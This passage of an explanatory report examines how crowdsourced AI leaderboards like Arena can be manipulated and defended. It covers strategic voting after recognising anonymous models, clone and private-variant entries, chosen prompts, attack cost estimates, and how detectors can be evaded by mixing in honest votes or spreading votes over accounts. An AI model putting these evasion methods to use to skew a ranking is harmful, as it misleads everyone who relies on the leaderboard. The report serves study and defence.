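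Recalculating the scores for every vote takes a lot of computing, so the researchers also tried a simple rule. The manipulator votes for the target if it appears, and otherwise votes for whichever answer seems worse. This only requires recognising one model. The rule's largest gain was 15 places, but the rule worked better near the top and brought 15 models into the top five. This is probably because it makes strong models lose to weak ones, which pulls down the competitors above a highly ranked target.

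The best predictor of how far a model could rise was the number of models scoring up to 50 Elo points above it. A model just below a tight cluster can pass several competitors with a small increase in its score. In November 2026, the top of Arena's text leaderboard was such a cluster.

These gains are much larger than the ones Min and colleagues found for highly ranked models, largely because the manipulator cast a larger share of the votes. Adding 10,000 votes to 100,000 gives the manipulator about 9% of the total, while adding 20,000 to 1.7 million gives about 1%.

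### How the cost grows with the leaderboard

Fleisig and colleagues varied their dataset from a quarter to twice its original size, always letting the manipulator control about 10% of the votes. The gains stayed about the same, so the number of votes needed for a given gain grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes.

Arena's text leaderboard had about 9.2 million votes in November 2026, 92 times as many as the original dataset. Scaled in proportion, the 10,000 added votes would become about 920,000. This extrapolates far beyond the tested range, which ended at 200,000 votes, and the larger datasets in the test consisted partly of repeated votes. Some of Arena's specialised leaderboards, such as those for code and search, are much closer in size to the study's dataset.

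The total number of battles also doesn't show the effect of having more models. Arena listed 427 models in November, with an average of about 43,000 battles each, compared with about 3,600 in the smaller dataset. A win for the target in one of its own battles would therefore have about 1/12 as much influence on Arena as in the study, rather than 1/92. But if the site chose models at random, the target would also appear about one-eighth as often, so the number of battles needed would still grow about 92-fold.

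The influence of a single vote gives a rough estimate of the cost today. At about 348/n Elo points per extra win, where n is the model's number of battles,

extra wins needed ≈ d · n / 348

where d is the number of points the target has to gain. This again assumes equally strong opponents and no ties or style control.

A model with 43,000 battles would need about 865 extra wins to make up the seven points that separated the top two in November 2026. If all 427 models were equally likely to appear, the manipulator would need about 185,000 battles to encounter the target model 865 times. Many older models have left the site, so the real number would be lower. With 100 models in rotation, for example, it would be about 43,000.

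A new model is a much easier target. A model with 4,273 battles, as Arena's leader had in mid-November, would need only about 86 extra wins to gain seven points. It would also appear more often than an older model. The gain would shrink as honest votes accumulated, but a temporary lead is enough for someone who has bet on which model will be first on a particular date.

### Evidence of real attacks

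All of the rank changes described here come from offline simulations using copies of old voting records. The researchers avoided the live leaderboard partly because a test there would have corrupted a ranking that other people rely on. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues told Arena about the weakness in August 2024, and Min and colleagues did so the following month.

A few experiments used the live site, but none tried to change a model's ranking. Singh and colleagues identified unreleased models there in a way that kept their votes from counting. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues ran 100 automated battles to test whether a program could vote despite the site's protection against bots, and it could. The program declared every battle a tie to avoid favouring any model. Arena might still have removed these votes before calculating the ranking.

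Arena said in January 2025 that it was not aware of any attempt to manipulate its leaderboard. The statement appeared in the paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, several of whom worked on Arena. Unlike outsiders, they had access to the full voting record, but they also had an interest in the site's reputation.

No one seems to have publicly reported a confirmed attack since. In November 2026, Fleisig and colleagues described what dishonest developers could do but gave no example of a developer doing it. When Arena announced its filter for arbitrary voting patterns, it did not accuse anyone of promoting a particular model.

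The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a strategic vote looks the same in the record as an honest vote from someone with unusual taste. A manipulator who spread a few hundred votes over many accounts might leave nothing that an outsider could find. The simulations show that such an attack could work under the simulated conditions, but not how often anyone has tried it.

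## Extra entries, chosen prompts and private testing

A leaderboard's ranking also depends on which models compete and what voters ask them. Developers can influence both, so they can raise a model's rank without false votes.

### Clones and lucky scores

The simplest method is to enter clones, or copies, of the same model and advertise whichever one gets the luckiest score.

Suppose a model's true strength is 1,500 Elo points and its score has a standard error of five points, or a published margin of about 10. Its main rival has a true strength of 1,507 and so many votes that its score is almost exact. The table shows what the first model's developer gains from entering several copies, if their errors are independent.

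| Copies entered | Average score of the best copy | Chance that the best copy beats the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 8% |
| 2 | 1,503 | 16% |
| 5 | 1,506 | 34% |
| 10 | 1,508 | 57% |

With ten copies, the weaker model is more likely than not to finish ahead of the stronger one.

Adding a clone of a model gives its developer another chance of coming first, which Hays and colleagues call the lottery-ticket effect. The clone also changes other models' scores by competing against them. This can help or hurt the developer, but Hays and colleagues proved that the change in scores becomes small when the leaderboard has many models and many votes per pair. The clone then helps if both the developer and its rivals have a reasonable chance of coming first, because a second attempt makes no difference to a model that is sure to lose or sure to win.

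A developer might care about being first among models with public weights, or among those below a certain price, rather than first overall. Hays and colleagues' proof also covers these narrower rankings.

If n developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 1/n chance of coming first. A developer who enters k copies raises that chance to

k / (k + n − 1)

With ten developers, entering five copies raises the chance from 10% to 36%.

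Hays and colleagues ran simulations to see how much clones might help on Arena. They used the scores from its largest leaderboards on 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths, and simulated the average number of votes per pair on each leaderboard for every pair of models. In the simulations, some models rose seven or more places when their developer added a single clone. Further clones also helped, but each added a little less than the one before.

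The largest gains were on the leaderboards for coding, expert questions and longer conversations, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair. A single clone there could raise the models that benefited most by about eight places on average. These models were clustered closely with others that had similar scores. Gains on the main text leaderboard were much smaller because it had more votes per pair. The best models also gained little, since a model that never falls below third place can rise by two places at most.

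The simulated voters followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the gains came from chance rather than any flaw in how people voted. However, these were gains in raw rank, and the confidence intervals would often show that the clone was too close to the models now ranked next to it to tell them apart.

### Copies of other models

A developer can also benefit from extra copies of a different model. Fleisig and colleagues call this strategic nomination. The best model to copy is one that usually beats a rival but loses to the developer's own model.

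Suppose a leaderboard has three models, A, B and D, and every pair has met 100 times. B beat A 55 to 45, and both beat D 60 to 40. The developer of A then enters model C, which loses to A 40 to 60 but beats B 55 to 45. Total wins decide the ranking because all pairs meet equally often.

| | Wins before C enters | Wins with one C | Wins with two copies of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 105 | 165 | 225 |
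| B | 115 | 160 | 205 |

A overtakes B as soon as C enters, and the second copy widens the lead, even though voters still prefer B when they compare the two directly.

This method would not work reliably if the Bradley–Terry model described voters perfectly, because B would then be slightly stronger than A and would also do slightly better against C. The method needs an entrant that breaks this pattern, perhaps because C is good at the kinds of question B answers badly.

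Fleisig and colleagues tested the method on the same public record of about 100,000 votes and 55 models that they used for strategic voting. For each target, they tried every other model as C and added up to ten copies of the most helpful one. The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to fourth. Most gains were between one and seven places, and the average was 2.7.

These figures probably overstate what new entrants would achieve. The researchers gave each copy the same results as the original, including any lucky ones. The average pair of models had met in only about 70 battles, so a model that seemed unusually good against a certain rival may just have been lucky. Picking the most helpful of 54 candidates favours models with such lucky results. A real copy would collect fresh votes and lose some of that advantage. Ten copies of a typical model would also add about 36,000 battles, more than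 a third of the original record.

Honest entries can also shift the rankings of other models. Fleisig and colleagues removed whole families of models from the record and compared how the rest ranked against one another. The presence of a single family could move an unrelated model up or down by as many as four places. Removing the same number of battles at random produced some of this movement, but not all of it. Claude models often had the largest influence, probably because one of them had been in 14,000 battles, more than any other model.

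Fleisig and colleagues knew of no leaderboard with a specific protection against strategic nomination. However, as of late October 2026, Arena's online policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, limited the leaderboard to "first-party foundation models". This rules out simply resubmitting another company's model, but a developer could still enter several similar models of its own.

### Prompts that favour the target

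Voters can help a model without recognising any of the models, by asking the kinds of question it answers best and then voting honestly. If the model is unusually good at Hungarian, for example, a supporter can write every prompt in Hungarian and choose the better answer each time. The model will win more often than it would with an ordinary mix of prompts.

To simulate this strategic prompting, Fleisig and colleagues found the language in which each target ranked highest and added up to 10,000 copies of existing battles in that language. The largest gain was again 15 places.

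| Model | Language of the added prompts | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reka Core | Hungarian | 33 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Croatian | 38 | 23 |
| Phi-3 Medium | Scots | 46 | 32 |

Ranks began to change with as few as 500 added prompts, about 0.5% of the votes in the dataset. The same share of the 9.2 million votes on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026 would be about 46,000.

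Many sudden prompts in Scots would be easy to notice, so the researchers repeated the test with categories that are harder to spot, based on whether a prompt required creativity, mathematics, specialist knowledge or complex reasoning. The largest gain was 14 places, almost as many as in the test with languages.

Luck probably inflated the language results. A language qualified with only 20 recorded battles, and a model can easily look excellent over 20 battles by chance. Copying those battles hundreds of times turns a lucky streak into a large lead. Consistent with this, models tended to rise further when their best language had fewer recorded battles. A supporter who wrote new prompts in that language would get new results, which might be worse for the model.

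Combining chosen prompts with copies of other models raised one target by 45 places, nearly the full length of the table, but only nine of the 55 models rose more than ten places. The combined test used copied results for both methods, so the same caution applies.

Strategic prompting is also hard to define as an offence. A Hungarian speaker who likes a model because it writes good Hungarian would produce the same votes as someone using Hungarian prompts to manipulate the ranking. If researchers later reuse the prompts as a fixed test, that test will favour models similar to the one they were chosen to promote.

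### The Llama 4 episode

Developers can also adapt a model to the people and prompts on Arena. The best-known case involved Llama 4, a family of models Meta released in April 2025. An experimental version of one of them, Maverick, ranked second on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

That version was not the one Meta released to the public. Meta had labelled it experimental and described it in fine print as "optimized for conversationality", according to an article from The Verge in the AI Incident Database. Many users still assumed it was the public model until they noticed that the public version lacked the expressive style and emojis that voters had seen.

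Arena released more than 2,000 battles so that people could read the answers themselves, and added the public version to the site. The news site The Decoder (2025) reported that on 12 April this version ranked 32nd. It cautioned that score differences between models were often marginal, so the 30-place gap may exaggerate the difference in quality.

Arena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters, in a statement reproduced on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (2025). It added that Meta's interpretation of the policy did not match what Arena expected from developers. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experimented with "all types of custom variants".

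Arena did not say which written rule Meta had broken. The site's 2024 policy let developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels and withdraw them (LMSYS, 2024). It restricted the public leaderboard to models that outsiders could use through public weights, an API or a public service. Listing an experimental version that differed from the public one is hard to reconcile with that restriction. But the policy did not forbid tuning a model for Arena's voters, and Arena itself had listed the model.

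Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that Llama 4's benchmark results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His remark was about Llama 4's published benchmarks in general, but it is consistent with what happened on Arena.

### Private variants and unequal data

Three weeks after the Llama 4 release, *The Leaderboard Illusion* made a broader criticism. Singh and colleagues collected battles from the live site between January and March 2025 and combined them with public records going back to January 2024. The combined data covered about two million battles, 243 public models and 42 developers.

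Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company whose models competed on Arena. They disclosed this and wrote that their experience as participants had led to the study. When they asked the organisers in November 2024 why one of their models appeared so rarely, they learned that some developers were testing several private variants at once.

In the weeks before Llama 4's release, the researchers found 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard and 16 more on the one for images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard during the three-month study. The researchers found none from academic laboratories. They identified the developers by asking the models who developed them, so some attributions may be wrong, and the study covered an unusually busy time for Meta.

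A developer with many variants can see all their scores privately and release only the best one. To measure how much scores vary by chance, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of their own model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

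The first gap could easily be due to chance. Each copy's score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so two identical models would often score 17 points apart. The second gap, 38 points, is harder to explain by chance alone and probably partly reflects a real difference between the versions.

Private testing also gives developers data. A developer that serves its model through its own API receives every prompt Arena sends to the model, while a developer whose model is hosted by someone else may get only 20% of the data. Testing more variants also brings in more prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

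Singh and colleagues estimated how the data from all battles was divided:

| Developers or models | Estimated share of the data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| 83 models with public weights | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

Some of the inequality came from differences in how often the site showed each model. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the highest daily figure for a model from Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. The site had also almost entirely stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected 89% of fully open-source models, 88% of those with public weights, and 80% of proprietary ones.

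Because Arena reweights battles, extra exposure doesn't directly raise a model's score. But the developer keeps the prompts it receives, and these help predict future ones. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

To test whether such data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much Arena data they used. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested the three versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

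| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the general knowledge score fell slightly. Arena data thus made the model better at Arena-style prompts but not more knowledgeable. That could still be an improvement for people who ask similar questions, but a higher ranking would mislead anyone who treats it as a measure of general ability.

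### Arena's reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena welcomed some of the recommendations but disputed several claims, most of all the size of the advantage from private testing.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the score gain from testing many variants at about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary, but about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. Arena objected that the result depended on how much the researchers had assumed the variants would differ. Its own simulation, which started from real Arena data, gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the paper's simulation did not separate the effect of picking a lucky score from that of picking a better model.

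Arena was largely right about how much luck can raise a score. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6.3 points. The highest-scoring of 50 equally good variants would, on average, score about 14 points (2.25 standard errors) too high, which is close to Arena's figure. A gain of 50 or 100 points would require variants that really differ in how much voters like them.

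But even 11 points can matter. In November 2026, that was more than the first-placed model's lead over the second on Arena, and nearly twice the gap between fifth and tenth place. Arena pointed out that the bonus fades as new votes arrive. The speed depends on whether the old votes still count. If they do, halving the bonus would take another 3,000 votes.

Arena sees choosing the better variant as a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This argument is strongest when the public gets the model that was tested and shares the preferences of Arena's voters. Willison wrote that bulleted lists and answers of a certain length tend to do well on Arena but don't necessarily make a model better. Selecting among many variants can reward such traits even if every vote is sincere.

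Arena replied that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals and were therefore not meaningfully different. This is correct, but a developer who can publish the higher score still gains places in the raw ranking from random variation.

Arena denied favouring larger laboratories. It said any developer could submit as many public and private variants as the site had capacity for, and that larger laboratories submitted more because they built more models. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Arena also denied that its policy was secret, because it had published rules on testing unreleased models in March 2024. Those rules covered private testing and withdrawal but did not mention testing several variants at once, so a developer who read them could easily have missed that option.

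Arena put the share of open models at 40.9% and accused the researchers of reporting only 8.8%. Much of the disagreement was about definitions. The 8.8% figure covers only fully open-source models, and adding models with public weights brings the researchers' own total to 38.6%.

**Training on Arena data.** Arena noted that the experiment used a fixed test and an AI judge, with no human votes. The experiment therefore doesn't show how far the model would have risen on the live leaderboard. ArenaHard's results have closely matched Arena's rankings in the past, but they could match less closely when a developer trains for such prompts.

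Arena said it showed the best models more often, whoever had made them, to improve the experience for users. This explains part of the difference in how often models were shown, but it also gives the developers of leading models more data to help them stay ahead.

### What the rules allowed and how they changed

In a policy published on 27 May 2025, LMArena, as the site was then called, first stated that every developer could test several private variants. It also explained how often each model would appear. A new model got five times the basic weight until it had 3,000 votes, and the top ten models got three times the basic weight. From June, the site would keep a public list of retired models.

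The table compares the main rules on private testing in 2024, in May 2025 and in late October 2026.

| Question | 2024 | May 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May a developer test several private variants? | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| May it withdraw an unreleased model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must Arena publish the scores of unreleased variants? | No | No | No |
| Does Arena mark scores that rest on pre-release votes? | No | Yes, until 2,000 new votes, after more than 10 parallel tests | Yes, until there are "enough" new votes |
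| Must a developer confirm that the tested and released models are identical? | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes, for models listed before their official release |

The last rule, which was already in the policy Arena published in April 2026, directly addresses the Llama 4 problem. A developer can now have a score listed before the official release only if it publicly promises to release the model within two weeks and confirms in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The policy includes no method for checking a model that runs only on the developer's own computers.

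Arena will not pause or stop a test of a public model, and it publishes the score whatever the result. The model must then stay available for at least 30 days. A developer therefore can't enter a series of public clones and withdraw those that happen to score low before their scores are published, though it can still do this with private variants.

Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to make two stronger changes: limit private variants, such as to three at a time, and permanently publish every variant's score. Arena has adopted neither. It still shares private test results only with the developer, along with conversations the developer can use to improve its models.

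Arena's policy has become less open about vote data. In May 2025 Arena promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard starting in July, so that anyone could reproduce it. In the 2026 versions of the policy, it promises only a portion of the data. Outsiders can see which models Arena lists, but not how many private variants a developer tried first or how those variants scored.

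## Login, vote limits and anomaly detection on leaderboards

Arena's rules for developers don't stop outsiders from casting dishonest votes. A leaderboard can make those votes harder to cast by requiring logins and limiting how often each person votes. It can also look for suspicious votes and discard them.

### What an attack costs

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues divide the cost of strategic voting into three parts:

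total cost = c_detector + ⌈N/m⌉ · c_account + N · c_action

Here c_detector is the cost of building software that recognises the target model, c_account is the price of one account, and c_action is the cost of one battle. N is the number of battles the attack needs, and m is the number each account can take part in. The brackets around N/m mean rounding up.

The formula accounts for detection only through m, which falls when the site blocks accounts. If an account is blocked after 50 battles, the manipulator has to get another one. The formula leaves out damage to the manipulator's reputation, which could be the most serious consequence for a well-known AI company.

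To estimate the cost of the detector, the researchers assumed that a manipulator would collect 50 answers to each prompt from 10 proprietary and 20 open-source models. Each prompt would cost about 13 cents per proprietary model and 5 cents per open-source one, or $2.20 in total, so 200 prompts would cost $440. On a site with no defences, a manipulator could cast every vote from one account at almost no cost, so the whole attack would cost little more than $440.

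The table shows how much various defences would add to the cost of a 45,000-battle attack, the size that moved a model from second to first place in the researchers' simulation. Only the $2.20 comes from their paper, and the other prices and limits are illustrative assumptions.

| Defence | Assumed price | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA in every battle | $2 per 1,000 | $90 |
| Login, 1,000 battles per account | $1 per account | $45 |
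| Login, 50 battles per account | $1 per account | $900 |
| Stronger identity check, 50 battles per account | $20 per account | $18,000 |
| New prompt and new detector for every battle | $2.20 per prompt | $99,000 |

CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, add little protection because commercial services solve them for a small fee. Requiring a login and limiting each user's votes work best together. A manipulator needs only one account if votes are unlimited, and the site has a much harder time telling who has reached the limit if users don't log in.

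The $99,000 figure for requiring new prompts, seemingly the strongest defence in the table, is based on the assumption that the manipulator has to train a new detector for every prompt. Min and colleagues built a classifier that also worked on prompts outside its training data. Training it took a few hours on two graphics processors, and halving the training prompts from 4,000 to 2,000 lowered its accuracy by only about two percentage points. A manipulator with such a classifier could use a language model to write thousands of different prompts at little extra cost. Developers who have watermarked their own model don't need a classifier.

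### Limits that reset

The cost formula treats m as a fixed limit, but limits on real websites usually reset. If each account can take part in d battles a day and the attack lasts T days, the manipulator needs about N/(d · T) accounts. With a limit of ten battles a day, 45,000 battles would take 4,500 accounts one day or 100 accounts 45 days. A daily limit is therefore a bigger obstacle for someone in a hurry, such as a trader whose bet on the leaderboard is about to settle.

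Yangsibo Huang and colleagues suggest basing the vote limit on how much honest people use the site, for example by setting it at the median. The 1.67 million votes in their data came from 477,322 users, an average of 3.5 votes each. Even a strict limit would probably not affect most users, but it would affect enthusiasts, who may supply a large share of the honest votes.

### A likelihood test for unusual voters

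If people have to log in, the site can also examine all of a person's votes together. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues propose a statistical test that compares a user's choices with those of normal voters:

1. The site uses past votes to estimate how likely a normal voter is to make each choice.
2. It multiplies the probabilities of all the user's choices to get their likelihood, L. This assumes that the votes are independent.
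3. It calculates T = −2 ln L, which is higher when the choices are less likely.
4. It simulates many normal voters and calculates T for each. If fewer than 1% of them have a T at least as high as the user's, it flags the user.

Suppose a user votes in ten battles, and in each one 80% of normal voters would choose the stronger model. A typical voter chooses the weaker model twice, which gives a T of 10.0. A user who chooses it six times has a T of 21.1. Only 0.6% of normal voters would score that high, so the site flags the user. If the user had chosen the weaker model only five times, the figure would be 3.3% and the site would not flag the user.

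At the 1% threshold, the test flags up to one in a hundred honest voters. If Arena had tested all 477,322 users once, it could have flagged almost 4,800 innocent people. As in the search for colluding reviewers, false alarms could outnumber real manipulators. Ignoring someone's votes is much less harmful than accusing a researcher of fraud, but it could still skew the ranking by removing the votes of people with unusual tastes.

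The test in this form also can't detect favouritism between equally popular models, because each choice has a 50% probability. A user who always votes for the target therefore has the same T as everyone else. This is a serious weakness near the top of Arena, where many battles are nearly even.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest looking instead for voters whose votes always help the same model, since honest votes should sometimes hurt it. Suppose each honest vote has a 50% chance of helping any given model. The chance that all 20 of an honest voter's votes help the same one of Arena's 427 models is then at most 0.04%, so a manipulator who always helped one model would stand out. But if a manipulator votes honestly half the time, only about 15 of the 20 votes will help the target. An honest voter would help about nine of the 427 models at least that often by chance.

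### Copying the public ranking

Yangsibo Huang and colleagues tested their detection method on simulated manipulators who always voted for the target model when it appeared. The method could identify manipulators who voted at random in all other battles, but those who used the published leaderboard to vote like normal users easily avoided detection.

The researchers' answer was to publish slightly false scores. The site adds random noise to the scores it shows each user, while keeping the true ones secret. A manipulator who copies the false ranking will then vote differently from a normal user. The site measures this with a likelihood ratio:

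Λ = probability of the votes if the user copies the false ranking / probability if the user is normal

Suppose 60% of normal voters prefer model A to model B, but the false scores imply that only 40% do. The ratio measures how many times more likely a set of votes is from someone who copies the false scores than from a normal voter. Each vote for B multiplies it by 1.5 (0.6/0.4), and each vote for A divides it by 1.5. A copier would vote for B in about 12 of 20 battles, which gives a ratio of about 5.

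More noise made manipulators easier to detect, but it also moved models further from their true ranks, which is a serious drawback for a site meant to publish an accurate ranking. In November 2026, only seven points separated the top two models on Arena's text leaderboard, so even a little noise would often have swapped them. Manipulators could also estimate the true order from the votes Arena releases.

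### How well the defences held in simulations

Min and colleagues tested three defences against their own attacks, in simulations with 20,000 dishonest battles.

The simplest defence addressed manipulators who abstain whenever the target model is absent. If a user made the same choice many times in a row, the site ignored that user's next 200 votes. This removed about 80% of the attack's gain, even with a threshold of 100 identical choices, which would affect few honest voters. But a manipulator can evade the defence by occasionally casting a random vote.

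The likelihood test caught these random votes, as intended. It also caught the strategy that uses the full voting record to choose the most helpful vote in every battle. When the researchers made about 20% of that strategy's votes normal, the detection rate fell to 20%, but the gain in rank shrank by less than 15%. Another version of the strategy, which uses only the published scores, was hard to detect even without this change.

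The third defence checked individual votes, so it would work even if the manipulator had many accounts. It discarded a vote if the losing model's expected chance of winning was above a threshold. The table shows how many places the target models still gained on average.

| Strategy | Threshold 90% | Threshold 80% | Threshold 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting only when the target appears | 5 | 5 | 3 |
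| Every battle, using the full voting record | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Every battle, using only published scores | 9 | 9 | 7 |

Even under the strictest filter, the strategies that used every battle still produced gains of six or seven places. A 70% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of 147 Elo points, so this filter would never discard a vote between two models closer than that. In November 2026, Arena's top 15 text models were all within 34 points of one another.

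The filter would also distort honest results. If one model really beats another 75% of the time, a site with a 70% threshold would discard every win by the weaker model and keep every win by the stronger one, making the gap between them look much larger than it is. If luck made an early score too high, the filter could also discard some of the votes that would have corrected it.

### Votes spread over many accounts

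A manipulator with many accounts can cast only a few suspicious votes from each. Suppose 200 accounts each vote for the target model in five battles against evenly matched opponents. An honest voter would do the same about 3% of the time, so even a test for favouritism would not flag any of these accounts at a 1% threshold. Together, however, the accounts have cast 1,000 votes for the target and none against it, which could not plausibly happen by chance.

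To see that pattern, the site has to work out which accounts belong together. It could look for accounts that were created on the same day, share an internet address, or are always active at the same times, and then run the test on the whole group. But honest people can also arrive in groups. Arena reported in September 2025 that an image model nicknamed nano-banana had brought a surge of traffic to its site.

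A site can also look for unusual changes in a model's results without grouping accounts. At November's average of 43,000 battles per model, a typical model would need about 865 extra wins to gain seven points. Suppose it normally wins half its battles and receives 4,000 honest votes a week. If a manipulator added all 865 wins in one week, the model's win rate for that week would jump to 59%, far more than chance could explain. Spreading the same votes over 20 weeks would raise the weekly rate to only about 50.5%, which is within normal weekly variation. But new honest votes would keep diluting their effect, so a slow attack would need more votes overall.

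These tests could detect unusual changes in a model's score, but not who was responsible. A rival might cast obviously suspicious votes for a model to get the model's honest votes thrown out. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues consider it almost impossible to stop a manipulator with enough money, who could hire many real people to vote. They therefore judge defences by how much they raise the cost of an attack.

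### Fake stars on GitHub

Fake approval is much better documented on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Users can give a project a star. Many people treat the number of stars as a sign of quality, but stars can be bought online.

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) reports about six million suspected fake stars, found with a tool called StarScout. The tool looks for accounts that do almost nothing except give a star, and for groups of accounts that star the same projects at about the same time. These patterns are strong evidence of coordination but don't prove that anyone paid for a particular star.

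One project that claimed to be a blockchain application contained hidden code that stole cryptocurrency. He and colleagues suspected that at least 109 of its 111 stars were fake. GitHub has since deleted the project. Most of the suspected fake stars promoted short-lived malicious projects like this one, but AI projects were among the main types of other projects that received them.

GitHub requires an account to star a project, but this alone did not prevent fake stars on a large scale. Fake votes on Arena are harder to produce because the voter first has to recognise an anonymous model. They are also harder to trace because Arena assigns battles at random. Fake GitHub accounts that star the same projects are easy to link, but a group promoting one model on Arena could vote on many different pairs, and their votes might have nothing in common except the model they help.

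### What leaderboards require in 2026

Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement*, last updated in March 2026, allows each person only one account and prohibits false identities. It bans automated access, "false, misleading, excessive, or bad-faith votes", and buying or selling votes. The ban on excessive votes is vague, especially since Arena's FAQ says users can vote as many times as they like.

An Arena account is easy to open. According to instructions that Arena updated in April, new users sign in with Google or confirm an email address, and temporary email addresses don't work. People who sign up by email don't have to give a name. Arena lists image and video comparisons among the features that require a login, but not text battles. People can use the site without logging in, with lower limits, but Arena doesn't explain in the instructions whether their votes count towards the ranking.

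Arena limits how often people can use each model and how often they can chat overall. In March it said users could not pay to remove these limits, so a manipulator can't buy a higher one. Arena does not publish the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how many accounts an attack would need. In August it was also testing a daily credit limit that did not apply to text and code battles.

The site uses several other defences:

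- **Bot protection.** By early 2025 Arena already used a commercial service to block bots and was adding CAPTCHAs, according to Yangsibo Huang and colleagues. The automated votes that Zhao and colleagues cast in October 2024 predate the CAPTCHAs.
- **Repeated prompts.** Since July 2025 Arena has kept only a limited number of votes for each of the most common prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. A manipulator who used 200 prompts for 45,000 battles would repeat each one 225 times and might trigger this filter. Rewording the prompts would probably avoid it.
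- **Questions about identity.** Arena uses a language model to find and discard conversations in which users try to make a model reveal its name. These account for less than 4% of votes.
- **Unusual voters.** Arena has not published the threshold for the filter it introduced in September 2025 or the number of votes it removes. It described the filter as a way to remove arbitrary votes, so it may not catch someone who consistently favours one model.

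In January 2026 Arena began applying its filters more consistently and reported that the rankings barely changed. This result is reassuring about the earlier rankings, but it doesn't show how many manipulated votes the filters miss. In March Arena restricted voting on videos to the person who wrote the prompt. Previously, other members of its online community could vote on the same videos, which would have made it easier for a group to support a chosen model.

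Arena may have good reasons for keeping some details secret, since manipulators who know which votes count can adjust their methods, but secrecy also makes its defences hard to judge. When a user made an unverified claim to have attacked Arena, the site replied that attackers might not notice when it filters out their votes, and it promised to release a test showing that this kind of attack fails. In an archived forum discussion of the claim, gwern noted that Arena had not said it blocked the attack.

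Some smaller leaderboards are stricter. TTS Arena's *Voting* explains the rules of a site that compares computer-generated voices. Voters must have a Hugging Face account that is at least 30 days old and must listen to enough of both clips before voting. They can't skip a comparison, so a manipulator can't just wait for the target model. A vote affects the public ranking only if the voter used an unchanged sentence supplied by the site, which prevents people from choosing sentences that suit a particular model. But manipulators could collect recordings of those sentences in advance to help them recognise the models.

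The operator of at least one small leaderboard, 3D Arena, has reported real attempts at manipulation. The site compares AI models that generate 3D objects, and it began requiring voters to log in to prevent cheating. Some users still tried to skew the votes against certain models, dylanebert wrote in *Preventing cheating*. The operator excluded some users from the count but did not publish the evidence, the number of users excluded or the effect on the ranking. Requiring login probably made it easier to find and remove all of these users' votes.

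### Identity checks, participation and privacy

Logging in is easy for most honest voters, because they already have an email address or a Google account. Requiring a phone number would make it more expensive to create many accounts. A passport check would make fake accounts even harder to create, but it would be a lot to ask of someone who casts three or four votes. Casual voters can leave if they dislike a check, whereas researchers accept some checks because they need conferences for their careers.

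Losing honest voters would also make manipulation easier. If a stricter check halved the number of honest votes for a new model, a manipulator would need only about half as many dishonest votes to achieve the same effect. At the prices assumed in the cost table, raising the cost of an account from $1 to $20 would then increase the total cost of accounts from $900 to $9,000, instead of $18,000. That is still a tenfold increase, but the model's margin of error would grow by about 40%. The remaining voters might also have different tastes from those who left.

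Yangsibo Huang and colleagues warn that people may use Arena differently if they lose their anonymity. For example, they might avoid questions about their health or employer, which would make the prompts less representative of how people use AI. Arena shares some conversations with researchers and AI developers after using software to remove personal information. If it also held voters' passport details or phone numbers, a data breach could connect private conversations to real names.

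Yangsibo Huang and colleagues mention risk-based authentication as a compromise, in which a site asks for more proof only when someone's behaviour seems suspicious. Most voters would never be asked, but honest people with unusual tastes would face more checks. A leaderboard could also let everyone vote and publish a second ranking based only on verified voters. If a model did much better among unverified voters, the organisers would have a reason to investigate, although the two groups might simply have different preferences.

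## Ranking rules that resist manipulation

Organisers use logins, vote limits and anomaly detection to keep dishonest votes off a leaderboard. They can also change the rule that turns votes into a ranking, so that manipulators gain less from the dishonest votes that get through. Voting theory shows that no useful rule can prevent all manipulation, but several proposals would weaken particular attacks.

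### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

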